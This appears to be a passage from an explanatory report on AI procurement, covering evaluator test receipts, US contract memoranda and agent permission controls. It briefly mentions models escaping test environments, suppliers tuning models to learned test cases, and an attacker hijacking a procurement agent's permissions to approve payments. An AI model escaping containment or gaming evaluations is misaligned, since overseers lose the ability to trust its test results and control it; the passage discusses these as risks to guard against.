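A buyer may learn months later that a test it relied on was invalid. An October 2026 commentary in SC Media, a security news outlet, considered what would happen if an evaluator found that it had set up a customer's test environment incorrectly. The evaluator may not be able to tell quickly which customers' tests used the faulty setup.

Reports from two developers can look like separate evidence when both result from the same mistake. Irregular, which supplied test environments to Anthropic and OpenAI, recently traced its customers' public disclosures of escaped models to the same fault in one test scenario.

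The SC Media commentary proposes three contract terms. The evaluator would give the customer a dated receipt for each test run, recording the version of the environment, its actual network access, the targets, the model's settings, whether other customers shared the system, and where to find the retained evidence. It would notify the customer of any serious fault in an environment the customer's tests had used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The customer could then require the evaluator to check all its past runs against the faulty setup and report the result.

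The retrospective right is the most valuable of the three because it forces the evaluator to keep good records before anything goes wrong. Customers should still hold their own copies of the receipts, since an evaluator can go out of business. The contract should also define what counts as a serious fault, or the evaluator will have to decide whether its own mistake is serious enough to report.

The benefits agency would then know how much evidence it had lost. Suppose a faulty marking program had spoiled 1,000 of the agent's 3,000 clean cases in stage 3. With only 2,000 cases left, the upper bound on the agent's error rate would rise from 0.1 percent to 0.15 percent, and human approval should return until the agent has handled another 1,000 cases. If the faulty test was the escape test, the agency would have no partial result and should disconnect the agent from live data that day.

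### Terms to put in the contract

A buyer can't restore a control in response to a change it never hears about, so much of this depends on the contract. In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets out terms for most federal agencies to include when they buy AI. Some of these terms are mandatory, and others are only encouraged. The periods in the middle column are again illustrative.

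| Term | What a buyer should ask for | What M-25-22 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Sixty days' notice of a new version, filter, hidden instruction, host or owner, with the old version still available | Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new features |
| Access for testing | The system as deployed, with permission to attack it | Suppliers must give agencies the access and time to test |
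| Evaluation records | Receipts and results for the length of the contract and two years after | Contracts must describe the supplier's testing; no set period for keeping records |
| Incident reporting | A report within 72 hours of an incident or test fault that affects the buyer's version | No such term in its list |
| Replacement | Export of data, prompts and logs, and help with a yearly rehearsal | Protection against lock-in is mandatory; a right to return to an older version is only encouraged |

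The memorandum is strongest on testing. Agencies must run independent evaluations on data they define themselves, which should resemble real use and be inaccessible to the supplier. An agency may let the supplier run the tests, but it must then watch closely and, if practical, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. Contracts can't stop an agency from sharing the results internally.

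The memorandum is weakest where a buyer most needs to restore controls. An agency could follow all its mandatory terms and still learn about a new model version from the news. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, AI that a contractor uses incidentally, and common commercial products such as word processors with built-in AI features, even though an employee could paste the same confidential record into one of those products as into a covered system.

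M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to renewals since then. It still appeared to be current in May 2026, when the OECD added the entry *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026) to its database of national AI policies.

A newer memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, adds requirements for language models that mostly concern truthfulness and political neutrality. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* explains that a company reselling someone else's model may have to disclose the system prompts and filters it has added, which would help an agency test the system it will actually use. But *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) notes that agencies should avoid requiring suppliers to disclose model weights, which rules out backdoor detectors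 that need them.

M-26-04 also tells agencies to write contracts that let them terminate for default if a supplier refuses to correct a breach of the neutrality rules. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Defense Department issued guidance in October to support the same policy. The GSA's clause, mandatory since 19 October, reserves a right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). An equally strong remedy would be sensible for an unannounced change of model, which could invalidate every test the agency had run.

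Buyers need to practice the replacement term as well as write it. The newsletter siliconsandstudio suggests that company boards track how many days it takes to move a working system to another family of models with acceptable quality, and whether anyone has tried it. For the benefits agency, copying the prompts to a new model might take an afternoon, but getting the new model back to stage 4 from nothing would take about six months.

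The agency can shorten this by running a second model on the 3,000 stage 2 cases, for which it already has the caseworkers' decisions. If the second model passes and staff have tested it with the gateway, it can start in stage 3 on the day the first model becomes unavailable.

### Tuning, small buyers and commercial pressure

Suppliers will tune their models to whatever evidence buyers ask for. This is fine when the evidence closely resembles the work, since the agency wants a model tuned to decide benefits cases correctly. It becomes a problem when a supplier learns the test cases. M-25-22 suggests keeping test data from the supplier, but this is difficult with a hosted model because every test question passes through the host's machines. The agency should ban the host from keeping its questions and draw new cases for each important test.

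Small buyers may never gather enough evidence to relax a control. A clinic with 20 referral letters a week would need nearly three years to collect 3,000, and its model would probably change several times before then. But the rule requires evidence only for relaxing a control, and a clinic can often afford to leave its controls in place. Checking every letter at $4 each costs about $4,000 a year. The clinic can also use evidence from publicly funded tests, or join with other clinics to test a shared configuration. According to the SC Media commentary, the retrospective right would also give smaller customers the direct answers that large AI developers can already get from their evaluators.

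The hardest objection is that commercial pressure relaxes controls and seldom restores them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imagined company that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool, gains the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

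Researchers have paid little attention to revoking permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke a permission they had already granted. Most of the commercial agents it examined do allow this, so when a company never withdraws a permission, a missing feature is usually not the reason.

If the agent's permission to work without approval expires every three months, the control returns even if a busy manager does nothing. Managers may simply renew every permission, but an auditor can check for this by counting how many controls were relaxed and how many were restored. If an organisation has relaxed 40 controls in two years and restored none, while its models changed version 12 times, its managers are almost certainly renewing permissions without looking at the evidence.
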